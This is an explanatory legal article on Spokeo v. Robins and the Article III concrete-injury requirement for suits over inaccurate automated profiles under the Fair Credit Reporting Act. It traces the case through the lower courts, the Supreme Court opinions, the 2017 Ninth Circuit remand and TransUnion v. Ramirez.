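# Spokeo v. Robins and the concrete-injury requirement in lawsuits over automated profiling

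## The inaccurate profile and the law Robins sued under

In *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2016), the US Supreme Court held that a company's breach of a federal statute is not enough on its own to let someone sue in federal court. The person suing must also have a concrete injury, meaning one that really exists, though it may be intangible, such as damage to reputation. The rule covers private lawsuits in federal court generally, but the case arose from a dispute over Spokeo.com, a website whose software had compiled an allegedly false profile of a man named Thomas Robins.

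Because of that origin, lawyers often cite the case in disputes over automated profiling, the use of software to assemble data about a person and infer traits, scores or matches from it. Data brokers, face-recognition firms and sellers of AI hiring tools all do some version of this, and people who sue them in federal court must meet the same requirement that Robins did.

### How Spokeo built a profile

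Spokeo, a company in Pasadena, California, ran a "people search engine". A visitor entered a name, phone number or email address, and the software searched a wide range of databases and displayed what it found about that person. The company listed its sources as phone books, social networks, marketing lists, business sites and other public sources, according to the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology's 2010 *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* to federal regulators. Spokeo said it used hundreds of these sources and that its algorithm combined the data into a single profile.

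A search by name led to a page in five parts. The first gave basic details such as address, age, religion, education, occupation, relationship status and number of children, along with photographs from social networks that might show the person. The others covered wealth, lifestyle, household and neighborhood. A search by phone number led to the same page if the number matched one on file. A search by email address instead looked for accounts under that address on 43 social networks. Some of the content was free. The rest, including a "Credit Estimate" and a "Wealth Level" that placed the person on a scale, required a subscription of $2.95 to $4.95 a month.

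Spokeo inferred much of this information rather than taking it from records. The lifestyle section might report that someone enjoyed gourmet cooking, collected sports memorabilia or was "self driven", but Spokeo did not disclose the data behind such conclusions. Errors could arise in at least two ways, because a source database could be wrong or the software could draw a wrong conclusion. The Center for Democracy and Technology noted that Spokeo acknowledged both. When the group's employees looked themselves up, they found significant mistakes in every profile. The check was informal and doesn't establish an error rate, and the group was asking for an investigation. However, Spokeo's co-founder Harrison Tang had also conceded in press interviews that the site was often inaccurate.

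At some point someone searched for Robins, and the software generated a profile of him. He later learned what was in it. By his account, it described him as married with children, in his 50s, and working in a professional or technical field, with a graduate degree. It rated his economic health "Very Strong" and put his wealth in the "Top 10%". Robins alleged that all of this was false, that the photograph was of someone else, and that he was out of work and actively looking for a job while the profile was online.

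Most of the errors were flattering, which made Robins's claim of harm less obvious than if Spokeo had invented a criminal record. As Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg summarized in her dissent, Robins argued that the profile made him look overqualified, likely to expect a higher salary than employers would pay, and less able to move because of his family. But his complaint did not identify who had run the search, so it left open whether any employer had seen the result.

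### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Robins sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970 to make credit reporting fair and accurate. The statute regulates "consumer reporting agencies", not everyone who publishes personal information. Whether a company is a consumer reporting agency depends on two linked definitions.

A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of living. Nearly any personal fact fits that description, but someone must also use the information, expect to use it, or have collected it as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, employment or certain similar things. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, usually for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on people in order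 to supply consumer reports to others. Purpose therefore matters a great deal. A page giving a man's age and marital status is probably not a consumer report if the seller expects only old school friends to read it, but it may well be one if the seller expects employers to use it in hiring.

Spokeo denied in its terms of use that it was a consumer reporting agency, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), it had supplied profiles to businesses in human resources, background screening and recruiting since at least 2008. The complaint also alleges that Spokeo bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms aimed at employment background checks, and put a "recruiters" tab at the top of its home page, where it urged recruiters to "Explore Beyond the Resume". In 2010 Spokeo changed its terms to forbid uses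 that the FCRA covers, but the Department alleged that it neither cut off its existing business customers nor made sure that they complied.

The government brought that case on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), separately from Robins's suit, and Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle it. The settlement did not resolve whether the law covered Spokeo. The FTC said when announcing the settlement that it was neither an admission by Spokeo nor a finding that the company had broken the law.

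The courts in Robins's own case also did not decide whether Spokeo was a consumer reporting agency. The trial judge found only that Robins had alleged enough to make it plausible that the law covered Spokeo. The Supreme Court assumed for the purposes of its opinion that Spokeo was a consumer reporting agency. Judge Diarmuid O'Scannlain (2017), in *Robins v. Spokeo, Inc.*, made the same assumption for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Their holdings on injury therefore rest on a premise that Spokeo disputed. The same legal definitions have since raised doubt about whether the law covers AI hiring tools.

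If the FCRA applies, it imposes a long list of duties. Robins at first invoked several, including duties to notify users of reports of their legal responsibilities and to post a toll-free number through which people can request their own reports. The most important turned out to be § 1681e(b), under which an agency must use reasonable procedures to achieve "maximum possible accuracy" in its consumer reports. A plaintiff must show both that the agency failed to follow such procedures and that it prepared a report containing something inaccurate. A mistake in a report is not enough to prove a breach, since careful procedures can still let one through.

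### What a violation is worth

The FCRA lets individuals sue to enforce these duties, and what they can recover depends on the company's state of mind. For a negligent violation, § 1681o allows actual damages, which compensate the plaintiff for losses he can prove, plus costs and attorney's fees. For a willful violation, § 1681n lets the plaintiff recover statutory damages of $100 to $1,000 without proving a loss. The court may add punitive damages, and the plaintiff also recovers costs and attorney's fees. Willful violations include those committed in reckless disregard of a duty as well as deliberate ones. Robins alleged that Spokeo knew its profiles contained errors and marketed them for hiring anyway.

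For one person, $1,000 is hardly worth a federal lawsuit. Robins, however, filed a class action, in which one plaintiff sues on behalf of everyone in a similar position. Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that a class has 10,000 members and that each is owed statutory damages for one willful violation:

- at the minimum, 10,000 × $100 = $1 million
- at the maximum, 10,000 × $1,000 = $10 million

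These figures leave out punitive damages and attorney's fees. Class members can recover statutory damages without evidence of their individual losses, which makes such a class manageable. If all 10,000 had to prove actual damages, the court would have to examine separately which jobs or loans each person had sought, who had read the profile, and how the reader had interpreted it. With statutory damages, members can rely largely on common evidence about the company's procedures and state of mind. Companies that hold files on millions of people therefore have a strong interest in any rule that makes individual harm relevant again.

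### Standing to sue

The Constitution supplied Spokeo with an argument for such a rule. Article III gives the federal courts power over "Cases" and "Controversies" only, and judges have long read those words to mean that a plaintiff needs a personal stake in the outcome. Lawyers call this Article III standing. It has three elements:

1. The plaintiff has suffered an injury in fact: a harm that is concrete, that affects him personally, and that has already happened or is imminent.
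2. The injury is fairly traceable to what the defendant did.
3. A favorable ruling is likely to remedy it, for instance by an award of money.

The plaintiff must eventually prove all three elements, but at the start of a case he only has to allege facts that would satisfy each one. If an element is missing, the court has no power to decide the merits, even if the defendant clearly violated the statute. In a class action, the named plaintiff must still have an injury of his own.

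Congress cannot waive Article III's requirement of an injury, yet section 1681n of the FCRA appears to let a person collect up to $1,000 without showing that the violation caused him any loss. Whether Robins could sue depended on whether the violation of a right that Congress had given him was itself an injury under Article III, or whether he needed something more, such as a lost job.

### From the trial court to the Supreme Court, 2010–2015

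Robins filed his complaint in 2010 in the federal district court in Los Angeles. Spokeo asked the court to dismiss it, and the judge, Otis Wright, changed his mind twice within a year.

On January 27, 2011, Wright dismissed the complaint. He found that Robins had alleged only that he had failed to find work and that he worried the errors might hurt his chances of getting credit, insurance or a job. Wright held that worry about future harm was not an actual or imminent injury, and gave Robins twenty days to amend the complaint. The amended complaint alleged that the profile had actually harmed Robins's employment prospects, and that continued unemployment had cost him money and caused him anxiety and stress.

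The new version succeeded at first. On May 11 Wright ruled that Spokeo's marketing of inaccurate information about Robins was an injury in fact, that it was traceable to the alleged FCRA violations, and that a judgment could remedy it. Spokeo also claimed immunity under the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for content that other people create. Spokeo said it passively displayed third-party content, while Robins said it developed original content from what it collected. Wright found the matter too unclear to settle at that stage and declined to dismiss the case on that basis.

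In the same ruling, however, Wright dismissed Robins's claim under California's unfair competition law, which is open only to people who have lost money or property. He did so because the allegations about damaged job prospects were conclusory. Wright had accepted the marketing of false information as an injury but rejected the account of lost income, so his finding of standing depended little on Robins's search for work.

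Spokeo immediately asked for permission to appeal, and Wright reconsidered his finding. On September 19, four months after making it, he issued a one-paragraph order that struck his discussion of standing, reinstated the January ruling and dismissed the case. He now called the harm to Robins's job prospects "speculative, attenuated and implausible", found no facts tracing it to Spokeo's alleged violations, and held that a violation of the FCRA does not in itself confer standing. If it did, he wrote, web surfers would flood the federal courts with complaints.

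Robins appealed, and on February 4, 2014, three Ninth Circuit judges unanimously reversed. Writing for the panel, O'Scannlain reasoned that when Congress lets private people sue over a provision, it implies that the provision gives them a right, and the terms on which they may sue define how far that right extends. Section 1681n does not require proof of actual damages for a willful violation, so a company can violate a person's right without causing any. Under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, the violation of a statutory right was usually a sufficient injury in fact.

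Spokeo argued that § 1681n still required a plaintiff to prove some actual loss, and that the $100 to $1,000 only replaced the calculation of its amount. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit had once called this reading reasonable, without adopting it. If the panel had agreed with Spokeo, it could have resolved much of the case without addressing the Constitution. But the panel sided with the Sixth and Seventh Circuits, which had allowed recovery without proof of harm.

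O'Scannlain accepted that the Constitution limits what Congress can do, and borrowed two tests from the Sixth Circuit to mark the limit. The plaintiff must allege a violation of his own statutory rights, and those rights must protect individuals rather than the public collectively. Robins passed both tests because the profile was about him and his interest in how a company handled his credit information was individual. The other two elements of standing followed almost automatically, because a company that violates a statute causes the violation of the right the statute creates, and damages can compensate for it.

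The panel could therefore set aside the facts that had troubled Wright. In a footnote, it declined to decide whether the harm to Robins's job prospects, or his anxiety about them, would have been a sufficient injury. Its ruling would also have covered a plaintiff with a secure job and no worries if a company had willfully violated his own rights under the FCRA. In both of its tests, the panel considered whether the injury was personal to Robins, but did not separately consider whether it was concrete.

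The Supreme Court had already shown an interest in this reasoning. The panel had relied in part on *Edwards v. First American Corp.*, a 2010 Ninth Circuit decision that also found an injury in the violation of a statute that did not require proof of overcharging. The justices agreed to review *Edwards* in 2011 but dismissed the case a year later without ruling on it. Spokeo's petition gave them a second opportunity to consider the reasoning, and they granted it on April 27, 2015, in a one-sentence order, *Spokeo, Inc. v. Robins* (2015).

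## What the Supreme Court required: an injury that is concrete as well as personal

The justices heard argument on November 2, 2015, and ruled on May 16, 2016. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for six of the eight members then sitting, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor joined Ginsburg's dissent. The majority vacated, or canceled, the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back for the appeals court to analyze Robins's injury again. The majority did not hold that Robins lacked standing.

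Both sides had reason to be disappointed. Spokeo had asked whether Congress, by letting people sue over the violation of a statute, can give standing to someone who has suffered no concrete harm. Alito focused instead on the limits of the courts' own power, as the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, pointed out. The legal journalist Amy Howe, in *Case on standing and concrete harm returns to the Ninth Circuit* (2016), called the result a narrow victory for Spokeo that might be temporary, and suggested that a Court with an empty seat may have "split the difference".

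### Why a personal injury was not enough

Alito started from the settled rule that a statute cannot override Article III. He wrote that an injury in fact must be both "concrete and particularized". An injury is particularized if it affects the plaintiff personally, even if many others are injured too, as when an industrial disaster hurts thousands of people. Alito took "concrete" in its dictionary sense, as "real" and not "abstract".

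The Supreme Court held that both of the Ninth Circuit's tests, which required an individual right belonging to Robins, concerned only whether his injury was particularized. An injury can meet that requirement without being concrete. If an agency omits a required notice when it sends an employer a report on one man, the omission concerns only his report, yet it may not affect him at all.

Alito wrote that earlier decisions had made clear "time and time again" that an injury must be both concrete and particularized, and he cited four of them. Ginsburg replied that those four, like many others, used the two words together without discussing what each one did. She did not deny that an injury had to be real. Her criticism of the precedents was fair, since they offered little guidance on how to test for concreteness separately.

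In a footnote in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court's majority gave a more practical reason for requiring an injury to be concrete as well as particularized. It imagined Congress giving everyone an individual right to clean air and allowing them to sue any company that violates any air-pollution law. Each plaintiff could then claim a violation of his own right, however far he lived from the pollution, so particularization would hardly limit such suits. The FCRA's accuracy rule raises less concern because it covers reports about identifiable people, but the footnote explains why the Court wanted a second test.

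### How to recognize an intangible injury

Alito cited earlier cases in which the Court had accepted intangible injuries to free speech and the free exercise of religion. He said judges should look to history and the judgment of Congress when deciding whether other intangible harms qualify.

Under the historical guide, courts ask whether the alleged harm has a "close relationship" to one that English or American courts have traditionally accepted as grounds for a lawsuit. Lawyers call the older harm a common-law analogue, after the law that judges built up case by case. Alito reasoned that history matters because standing comes from the Constitution's reference to cases and controversies, and the meaning of those words depends on what courts historically did.

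Congress's judgment matters because legislators are well placed to identify intangible harms. They can allow lawsuits over real injuries for which courts previously offered no remedy. Alito also quoted Justice Anthony Kennedy's view, from a 1992 case, that Congress may define injuries and describe chains of causation that give rise to a case where none existed before. But a statute that grants a right and authorizes people to sue over its violation does not automatically give a plaintiff an injury in fact. Scholars have read this as a constitutional limit on Congress's power to let private parties sue one another. In *The New Standing Doctrine*, Flaherty and Ogren call that reading a misunderstanding.

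Of the two guides, Congress's judgment helped Robins more than history did. Defamation is the obvious historical comparison, because Spokeo had allegedly published falsehoods about him, but defamation law protects reputation and most of these falsehoods were flattering. As for Congress's judgment, Alito accepted that Congress "plainly sought to curb the dissemination of false information" when it required consumer reporting agencies to follow careful procedures. He did not rank the guides or explain what a judge should do when they conflict.

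Justice Alito also did not specify how much deference Congress deserves. Justice Elena Kagan, who had joined his opinion, argued for generous deference in her *TransUnion* dissent. She would have courts override a right to sue only if Congress could not reasonably have thought that the suit would help compensate for or prevent the harm.

Critics object to the extra scrutiny. Bayefsky (2018), in *Constitutional Injury and Tangibility*, observed that *Spokeo* subjected intangible harms to an arguably more demanding inquiry than physical or economic harms. Beske (2026), in *Article III's Constraints on the Legislative Power*, argues that the Court's recent standing decisions draw judges into legislative work and leave Congress to respond to harm after it happens instead of preventing it. Her objection applies well to the FCRA's accuracy rule, which requires careful procedures to stop errors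 before they hurt anyone.

### When a broken procedure is enough

Alito wrote that Robins, who was suing over a procedure, could not satisfy Article III by alleging "a bare procedural violation, divorced from any concrete harm". He relied on *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009). There, several organizations had challenged the U.S. Forest Service for exempting small fire-rehabilitation and timber-salvage projects from certain procedures. The Court held that losing a procedural right does not create standing unless the loss affects some concrete interest of the plaintiff.

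In the next paragraph, however, Alito wrote that a "risk of real harm" can be concrete, and that the violation of a procedural right is sometimes enough. In such a case the plaintiff "need not allege any additional harm beyond the one Congress has identified".

Alito gave two kinds of example. The first comes from defamation law, where courts have long allowed people to recover for harms that are difficult to prove or measure. He cited the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law published by the American Law Institute, on libel and slander per se. Libel is defamation in writing or another lasting form. Slander per se is a spoken accusation, such as one of serious crime, that courts treat as harmful in itself. Under the *Restatement*, someone who publishes a libel can be liable even though "no special harm or loss of reputation results".

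His other examples involve informational injury, which means being denied information that a statute entitles a person to receive. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters could not obtain information that Congress had decided to make public. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), two advocacy organizations could not obtain information that they said the government had to disclose under a law on federal advisory committees. The Court found the injury sufficient in both cases.

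So a procedural violation may be a concrete injury without additional harm, unless it is a bare violation. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove (2016), in *When Is a Person Harmed by a Privacy Violation?*, complained that the Court had given no test for telling bare violations from the others. Congress had let consumers sue over a failure to comply with "any requirement" of the FCRA, and Solove inferred that Congress regarded every such failure as an injury.

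The two statements are consistent if "additional" is read strictly. If the government refuses to give a voter a document, he is already worse off because he doesn't have it, and he need not also prove that he would have voted differently. A libel victim likewise need not prove that he lost a customer. A bare violation, by contrast, leaves the plaintiff in the same position as if the company had obeyed the law, with no significant new risk.

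This reading is still hard to apply to claims about inaccurate profiles, because the harm develops in stages. A company uses careless procedures, its software produces a false statement, someone reads the statement, and the reader acts on it. Robins alleged the first two stages and said that someone had run a search, but he did not identify a reader who had turned him down. Alito did not say at which stage the injury becomes concrete. He referred to a "material risk" and a "degree of risk" without saying how likely the harm must be.

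Lower courts struggled to reconcile these statements. Justice Thomas wrote in 2021 that doing so "has proved to be a challenge" and pointed to a collection of inconsistent decisions. The law review article *Spelling Out Spokeo* extracted a six-stage test from the opinion and found that each stage still gave courts and litigants considerable leeway.

### The missing notice and the wrong zip code

Alito gave two examples of violations that may be harmless. An agency might fail to give the user of a report a notice that the FCRA requires, even though the information in the report is entirely accurate. Or it might disseminate an incorrect zip code. He found it "difficult to imagine" how that, "without more, could work any concrete harm".

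Solove objected to the notice example because accuracy is not the FCRA's only purpose, since Congress also wrote of fairness, confidentiality, relevance and proper use. The notice sets out the responsibilities of report users under the Act, and an employer who never receives it might use an accurate report unlawfully and harm the applicant. But Alito claimed only that a missing notice *may* cause no harm, which is correct when the employer already knows the rules and follows them.

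Justice Alito wrote only that it is hard to imagine how an inaccurate zip code alone could cause a concrete injury. The IAPP put this somewhat more strongly, reporting that the Court had explicitly ruled out such an injury. Solove gave examples of how a wrong zip code could do harm. People draw conclusions about wealth, race and religion from where someone lives. An employer who needs staff on call might pass over an applicant who seems to live far away, and a zip code that does not match the address on an application might make the applicant look dishonest.

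None of the three opinions considers software that uses a zip code to calculate something else. As an analysis of how the rule might apply, suppose that a lender rejects anyone who scores below 60, and that an applicant's other data earn him 55 points. All of these numbers are invented:

- with the correct zip code, worth 10 points, he scores 55 + 10 = 65 and gets the loan
- with the wrong zip code, worth 2 points, he scores 55 + 2 = 57 and does not

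The lost loan would probably be a concrete injury, the "more" that Alito's example lacked. If the same man's other data had earned 70 points, he would have received the loan with or without the error. The harm therefore depends on the error, what the software does with the zip code, and who relies on the result.

That may be hard for a plaintiff to show. He would need to learn whether the score used his zip code, how much weight the zip code carried, and where the lender set its threshold. The companies may not disclose any of this. A class action would be harder still. Thousands of people might have wrong zip codes in the same database, but only some would have fallen below a lender's threshold as a result, and a court might have to find out which ones.

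### What the majority left undecided

The Court did not decide whether the errors about Robins were more like a wrong zip code or more like a libel. In a footnote, Alito wrote that the majority expressed no view about types of false information other than a wrong zip code, and left that issue to the Ninth Circuit. This included the statements about Robins's age, family, job, education and wealth.

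On remand, the Ninth Circuit had to decide whether the violations Robins alleged "entail a degree of risk sufficient to meet the concreteness requirement". The majority found the Ninth Circuit's reasoning incomplete but took no position on whether that court had been right to find an injury in fact. The majority also did not examine causation or remedy, the other two elements of standing.

### Justice Thomas on private and public rights

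Justice Clarence Thomas joined the Supreme Court's opinion in full but wrote separately to propose a clearer dividing line. He distinguished private rights, which belong to people as individuals, from public rights, which involve duties to the whole community.

Private rights traditionally include property, contract and personal security, which covers reputation. According to Thomas, courts historically presumed an injury when someone violated such a right. A landowner did not have to prove damage to sue a trespasser who had merely set foot on his property. Normally only the government could enforce public rights, which include the use of highways and waterways and general compliance with regulatory law. A private person suing over a public nuisance, for example, had to show special damage of his own, because otherwise "every subject in the kingdom" could harass the offender with a separate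 suit.

Thomas saw the same concern behind modern standing law. A private citizen who sues to make a government agency obey the law may draw judges into political disputes and take over work that belongs to the executive. Those problems are generally absent when one private party sues another over his own rights. Thomas therefore thought that Congress could create new private rights and let people sue when those rights were violated, without having to show any further harm.

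Justice Thomas's concurrence applied the distinction between public and private rights to two of the FCRA duties that Robins had invoked. Spokeo owed the public collectively a duty to post a toll-free number for requesting reports, so Robins could not sue over a missing number without showing that it had harmed him individually. The accuracy rule might be different, because it protects information about "the individual about whom the report relates". If Congress meant to create a duty to Robins personally, Spokeo's violation of it would be a sufficient injury, even if no employer had read the profile and the errors were flattering.

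In 2016, Thomas left it to the Ninth Circuit to decide whether agencies owe the accuracy duty to individuals. In his *TransUnion* dissent, he concluded that they do. He relied on the text of the rule and on § 1681n, which makes a company that willfully violates a requirement with respect to a consumer "liable to that consumer".

Thomas's approach comes close to the Ninth Circuit's two tests from 2014. It is easier to apply than Alito's because a judge would mainly interpret the statute rather than estimate risks. But it gives Congress a great deal of control over who can sue. The majority in *TransUnion* objected that it would "largely outsource Article III to Congress", because legislators could turn any general regulation into a private right by phrasing it as a duty to individuals. The clean-air law is the majority's main example.

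The objection is serious for a statute like that but weaker for the accuracy rule, which gives a claim only to the person a report describes. Thomas had more success in a dispute with the government, *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021). As the online law journal Jotwell notes, he carried the core of his argument into his majority opinion in that case, which allowed a suit for nominal damages over a past violation of free speech.

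### Justice Ginsburg's case for letting Robins proceed

Ginsburg agreed with much of the majority's account of the law. She accepted that an injury must be real, and noted that the majority treated Robins's injury as particularized. She disagreed with the remand because she thought his complaint already alleged a concrete injury, and she would have affirmed the Ninth Circuit's judgment.

She pointed out that a court had to assume at this early stage that Robins's factual allegations were true. Spokeo had allegedly misinformed people about his education, family and economic status while he was looking for work. Unlike an incorrect zip code, she wrote, those errors "could affect his fortune in the job market". She quoted a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology and others on how the profile might put employers off, and another by legal scholars who observed that a suitor might lose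 a woman if she read that he was married.

Ginsburg also compared the case with *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), in which the Court had accepted an injury to a person's statutory right to truthful information about available housing. Congress had created that right to combat racial discrimination, and she argued that it had created the FCRA's accuracy rule to protect consumers from the spread of false credit information, which was what Robins complained of.

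Part of her argument depends on Robins's own statement that the profile caused "actual harm" to his employment prospects. This part is weaker, because his complaint named no employer who had rejected him and Wright had already dismissed the allegation as speculative. Her argument that the errors could harm him is stronger, because it requires only a risk of harm, which the majority had agreed may be sufficient.

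The majority never explained why the risk that Ginsburg described might be too small. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit had expressly declined to consider Robins's job prospects, so the justices had no appeals court ruling on the point to review. That was a reason for caution and offers some defense of the remand, but it doesn't rebut her claim that the complaint was already sufficient. Neither does the zip code example, because the majority chose a trivial error, which is a poor guide to whether a false degree or a false job causes harm. O'Scannlain and his colleagues had to work out that difference on remand.

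## When a false profile is a concrete injury: the 2017 appeal ruling and the 2021 TransUnion limit

O'Scannlain and his colleagues ruled for Robins again on August 15, 2017. Robins had argued that Spokeo's alleged violation of the accuracy rule was enough by itself, because Congress wrote the FCRA to protect people's interest in accurate reports. In the Ninth Circuit's *Thomas Robins v. Spokeo, Inc.* (2017), O'Scannlain found this too broad, but he accepted that some violations are concrete injuries without any further harm. To identify them he borrowed two questions from *Strubel v. Comenity Bank*, a 2016 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York:

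1. Did Congress establish the provision to protect the plaintiff's concrete interests, as opposed to purely procedural rights?
2. If so, did this particular violation actually harm those interests, or create a material risk of harm to them?

### An interest in accurate reports

O'Scannlain readily found that the accuracy rule protects a concrete interest. He thought the consequences of serious errors were obvious because employers and lenders use consumer reports so widely. He also saw a practical reason to let people sue without proof of a lost job or loan, since a consumer may struggle to learn who has read his report or will read it next.

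O'Scannlain compared the harm to defamation at common law. Courts had long allowed people to recover, without proving further damage, for false statements that they had traits incompatible with their trade or profession. One purpose of that rule was to let people expose a false rumor before it hurt them. Spokeo objected that defamation requires a statement that damages reputation, while the FCRA covers any inaccuracy. O'Scannlain conceded the difference but replied that the Supreme Court had asked for a close relationship to a traditional harm, and that Congress had chosen to protect against a harm "closely similar in kind" to the older ones.

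### Why flattering errors could hurt

Robins also had to show that Spokeo's violation had affected his interest in accuracy. This was easier under § 1681e(b) than under most of the FCRA, because a plaintiff must prove that the report contained an error, and Spokeo had allegedly published Robins's report online. But the panel took the Supreme Court's zip code example to mean that judges must look at what the errors were.

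O'Scannlain admitted that the errors about Robins could have been worse, since Spokeo might have understated his education or wealth. However, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, had backed Robins's argument that flattering errors can make an applicant look overqualified. It added that they can make an employer doubt the applicant's truthfulness, for example if the profile lists a graduate degree and his résumé does not.

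The panel did not find that any of this had happened, and it accepted that the likelihood of harm to his job search was debatable. It was enough that employers may care about an applicant's age, marital status, education and work history. Wright had dismissed the case partly because the damage to Robins's job prospects was speculative. The panel avoided that problem by judging how important the information was instead of how likely Robins was to miss out on a job.

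Spokeo raised the problem again by citing *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). The plaintiffs in *Clapper* believed the government would probably intercept their communications, and they asked the courts to strike down the statute that authorized the surveillance. The Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Spokeo argued that rejection by some future employer did not meet that standard. O'Scannlain replied that *Clapper* was about injuries that had not yet occurred, whereas Spokeo had already published the report, and publishing it was the injury. Losing a job would be an additional harm, so its likelihood did not matter.

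This reasoning works only if publishing a materially false report is harmful in itself, as in libel. In a footnote, the panel declined to consider whether a person would have a concrete injury if a company prepared a false report about him but never published it. It also gave no opinion on trivial errors, such as an age wrong by a day or a fortune wrong by a dollar. It did not rule on Robins's complaints about missing notices and the toll-free number, which he now described only as examples of Spokeo's careless procedures. O'Scannlain observed that as separate claims they would have faced "great difficulty" because they did not depend on any inaccuracy.

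### How Robins's case ended

Spokeo asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again, arguing that the 2016 opinion had confused lower courts. The justices refused on January 22, 2018. The parties settled after mediation, and the case ended on March 12, 2019 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *Spokeo Update: Parties Settle Long Running FCRA Dispute*, 2019).

Wright, who had twice dismissed the case, signed the Central District of California's *Order Approving Stipulation for Prospective Relief* (2019), which awarded no damages. For three years Spokeo had to link to its opt-out form from its privacy page, warn visitors on every profile not to use it for hiring, credit, insurance or housing, and make buyers agree to that condition. It could publish numerical credit estimates only with similar warnings. The order also required Spokeo to state on its site that it was not a consumer reporting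 agency. The courts had assumed for nearly nine years that it was one, but never decided the question.

### A terrorist alert based on two names

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court took up the question about unpublished reports that the Ninth Circuit had set aside. This case also began with crude automated profiling. TransUnion is one of the three largest US credit reporting agencies, and from 2002 it sold an add-on that screened people against a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. American businesses generally may not deal with anyone on that list. The software compared only first and last names, and if both matched, TransUnion put an alert on the consumer's credit report. It didn't check even dates of birth, though thousands of law-abiding Americans share a name with someone on the list.

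TransUnion had been warned about false matches. As Justice Thomas recounted in his dissent, Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, sued in 2005 because the company had matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. The jury awarded her $50,000 in actual damages and added a handwritten note urging TransUnion to overhaul its practices. The company began requiring exact name matches and calling people a "potential match", but it still did not check birth dates.

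In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car from a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealership ran a credit check, and a salesman refused to sell to him because he was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought the car in her name. When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent a copy without the alert, and then a separate letter saying his name was a potential match. The letter did not include the summary of legal rights that the FCRA requires with each disclosure.

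Ramirez sued on behalf of everyone to whom TransUnion had sent a similar letter between January 1 and July 26, 2011. The class had 8,185 members. Before trial, both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent potential creditors the reports of only 1,853 of them, including Ramirez, during those seven months. The jury found willful violations and awarded the same sum to every member. The Ninth Circuit then reduced the punitive part:

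- jury's award: $984.22 in statutory damages + $6,353.08 in punitive damages = $7,337.30 each, or about $60.1 million for 8,185 people
- after the reduction: $984.22 + $3,936.88 = $4,921.10 each, or about $40.3 million

### The letter in the desk drawer

On June 25, 2021, the Supreme Court reversed by a 5–4 vote. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that each class member must have standing for every claim on which they seek damages.

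The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to businesses had standing to sue under the accuracy rule, because their injury was close to defamation. TransUnion argued that the label "potential match" was literally true. Kavanaugh answered that a historical comparison does not require "an exact duplicate" and that being labeled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labeled a terrorist. Ramirez had presented no evidence about how any business treated the other 1,852, but the majority required none because it considered sending such an alert to a business a sufficient injury.

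The other 6,332 class members had the same alert in their files but lacked standing because the alerts had not been published, as defamation law requires. Kavanaugh compared the alerts to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer, reasoning that "a letter that is not sent does not harm anyone," however insulting it is.

These plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of their reports outside the seven months covered by the agreement about dissemination. The law allowed them to claim for 46 months, and people usually request their own credit file when they are about to apply for something. Kavanaugh called this "a serious argument" but found the inference too weak, since their lawyers could have contacted them and collected evidence. Class members therefore have to prove dissemination, which makes statutory damages less convenient for class actions.

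The case later settled on similar lines, with TransUnion agreeing to a $9 million fund for the 1,853 and for any of the 6,332 who could show that a third party had received the alert, according to Orrick's *District Court grants final approval in a FCRA case* (2022). The reduced award of $4,921.10 each would have come to about $9.1 million for the 1,853 alone, and the fund also had to cover legal fees.

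### Risk supports an injunction, not damages

The 6,332 also relied on *Spokeo*, where Alito had written that a risk of real harm can be concrete. They argued that a company that sells credit reports might sell theirs at any time. Kavanaugh pointed out that Alito had cited *Clapper*, whose plaintiffs wanted an injunction, a court order to stop future conduct. A court can still prevent a harm that is imminent and substantial, but damages compensate for what has already happened. He gave the example of a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver and has nothing to sue over because she arrives safely, even though she was in danger.

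Alito had cited libel right after mentioning risk. Kavanaugh explained that the law presumes an actual harm when someone publishes a libel, even if nobody can measure it, while a risk of harm may never lead to any.

Justice Kavanaugh allowed one possible exception, for a risk that itself causes a separate injury. A woman who knows that her file labels her a potential terrorist might suffer real distress while she waits for a lender to see it. The majority did not decide whether such distress would be a concrete injury, because the 6,332 class members had not claimed distress or proved that they knew about the alerts.

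Thomas objected that *Spokeo* could not have meant this. Robins had also sued for statutory damages, yet the Supreme Court had sent his case back for a ruling on the "degree of risk". That instruction made little sense if risk never counts in a suit for damages. Thomas was right about this, and the majority is better understood as narrowing *Spokeo* than as applying it.

### Unopened mail and unread files

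All 8,185 class members also sued over the two mailings, one of which omitted the alert and the other the summary of rights. The majority treated these as formatting errors and held that only Ramirez, whose standing TransUnion had not seriously contested, had standing. The plaintiffs had no evidence that anyone else had opened the envelopes, been confused by them, or would have corrected the file after receiving the right documents.

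The federal government suggested that the plaintiffs had suffered an informational injury, like the voters in *Akins*. Kavanaugh disagreed because the plaintiffs had received the information, though in the wrong form, and because *Akins* concerned a law that entitles the public to certain records. He added that withholding information counts as an injury only if it has some adverse effect, such as leaving a person unable to fix an error before it reaches a lender. That requirement makes it harder for people to enforce rights to see their own data. The Congressional Research Service, in *Privacy Law and Private Rights of Action*, warned Congress that many newer privacy laws and proposals contain such rights and might face the same obstacle.

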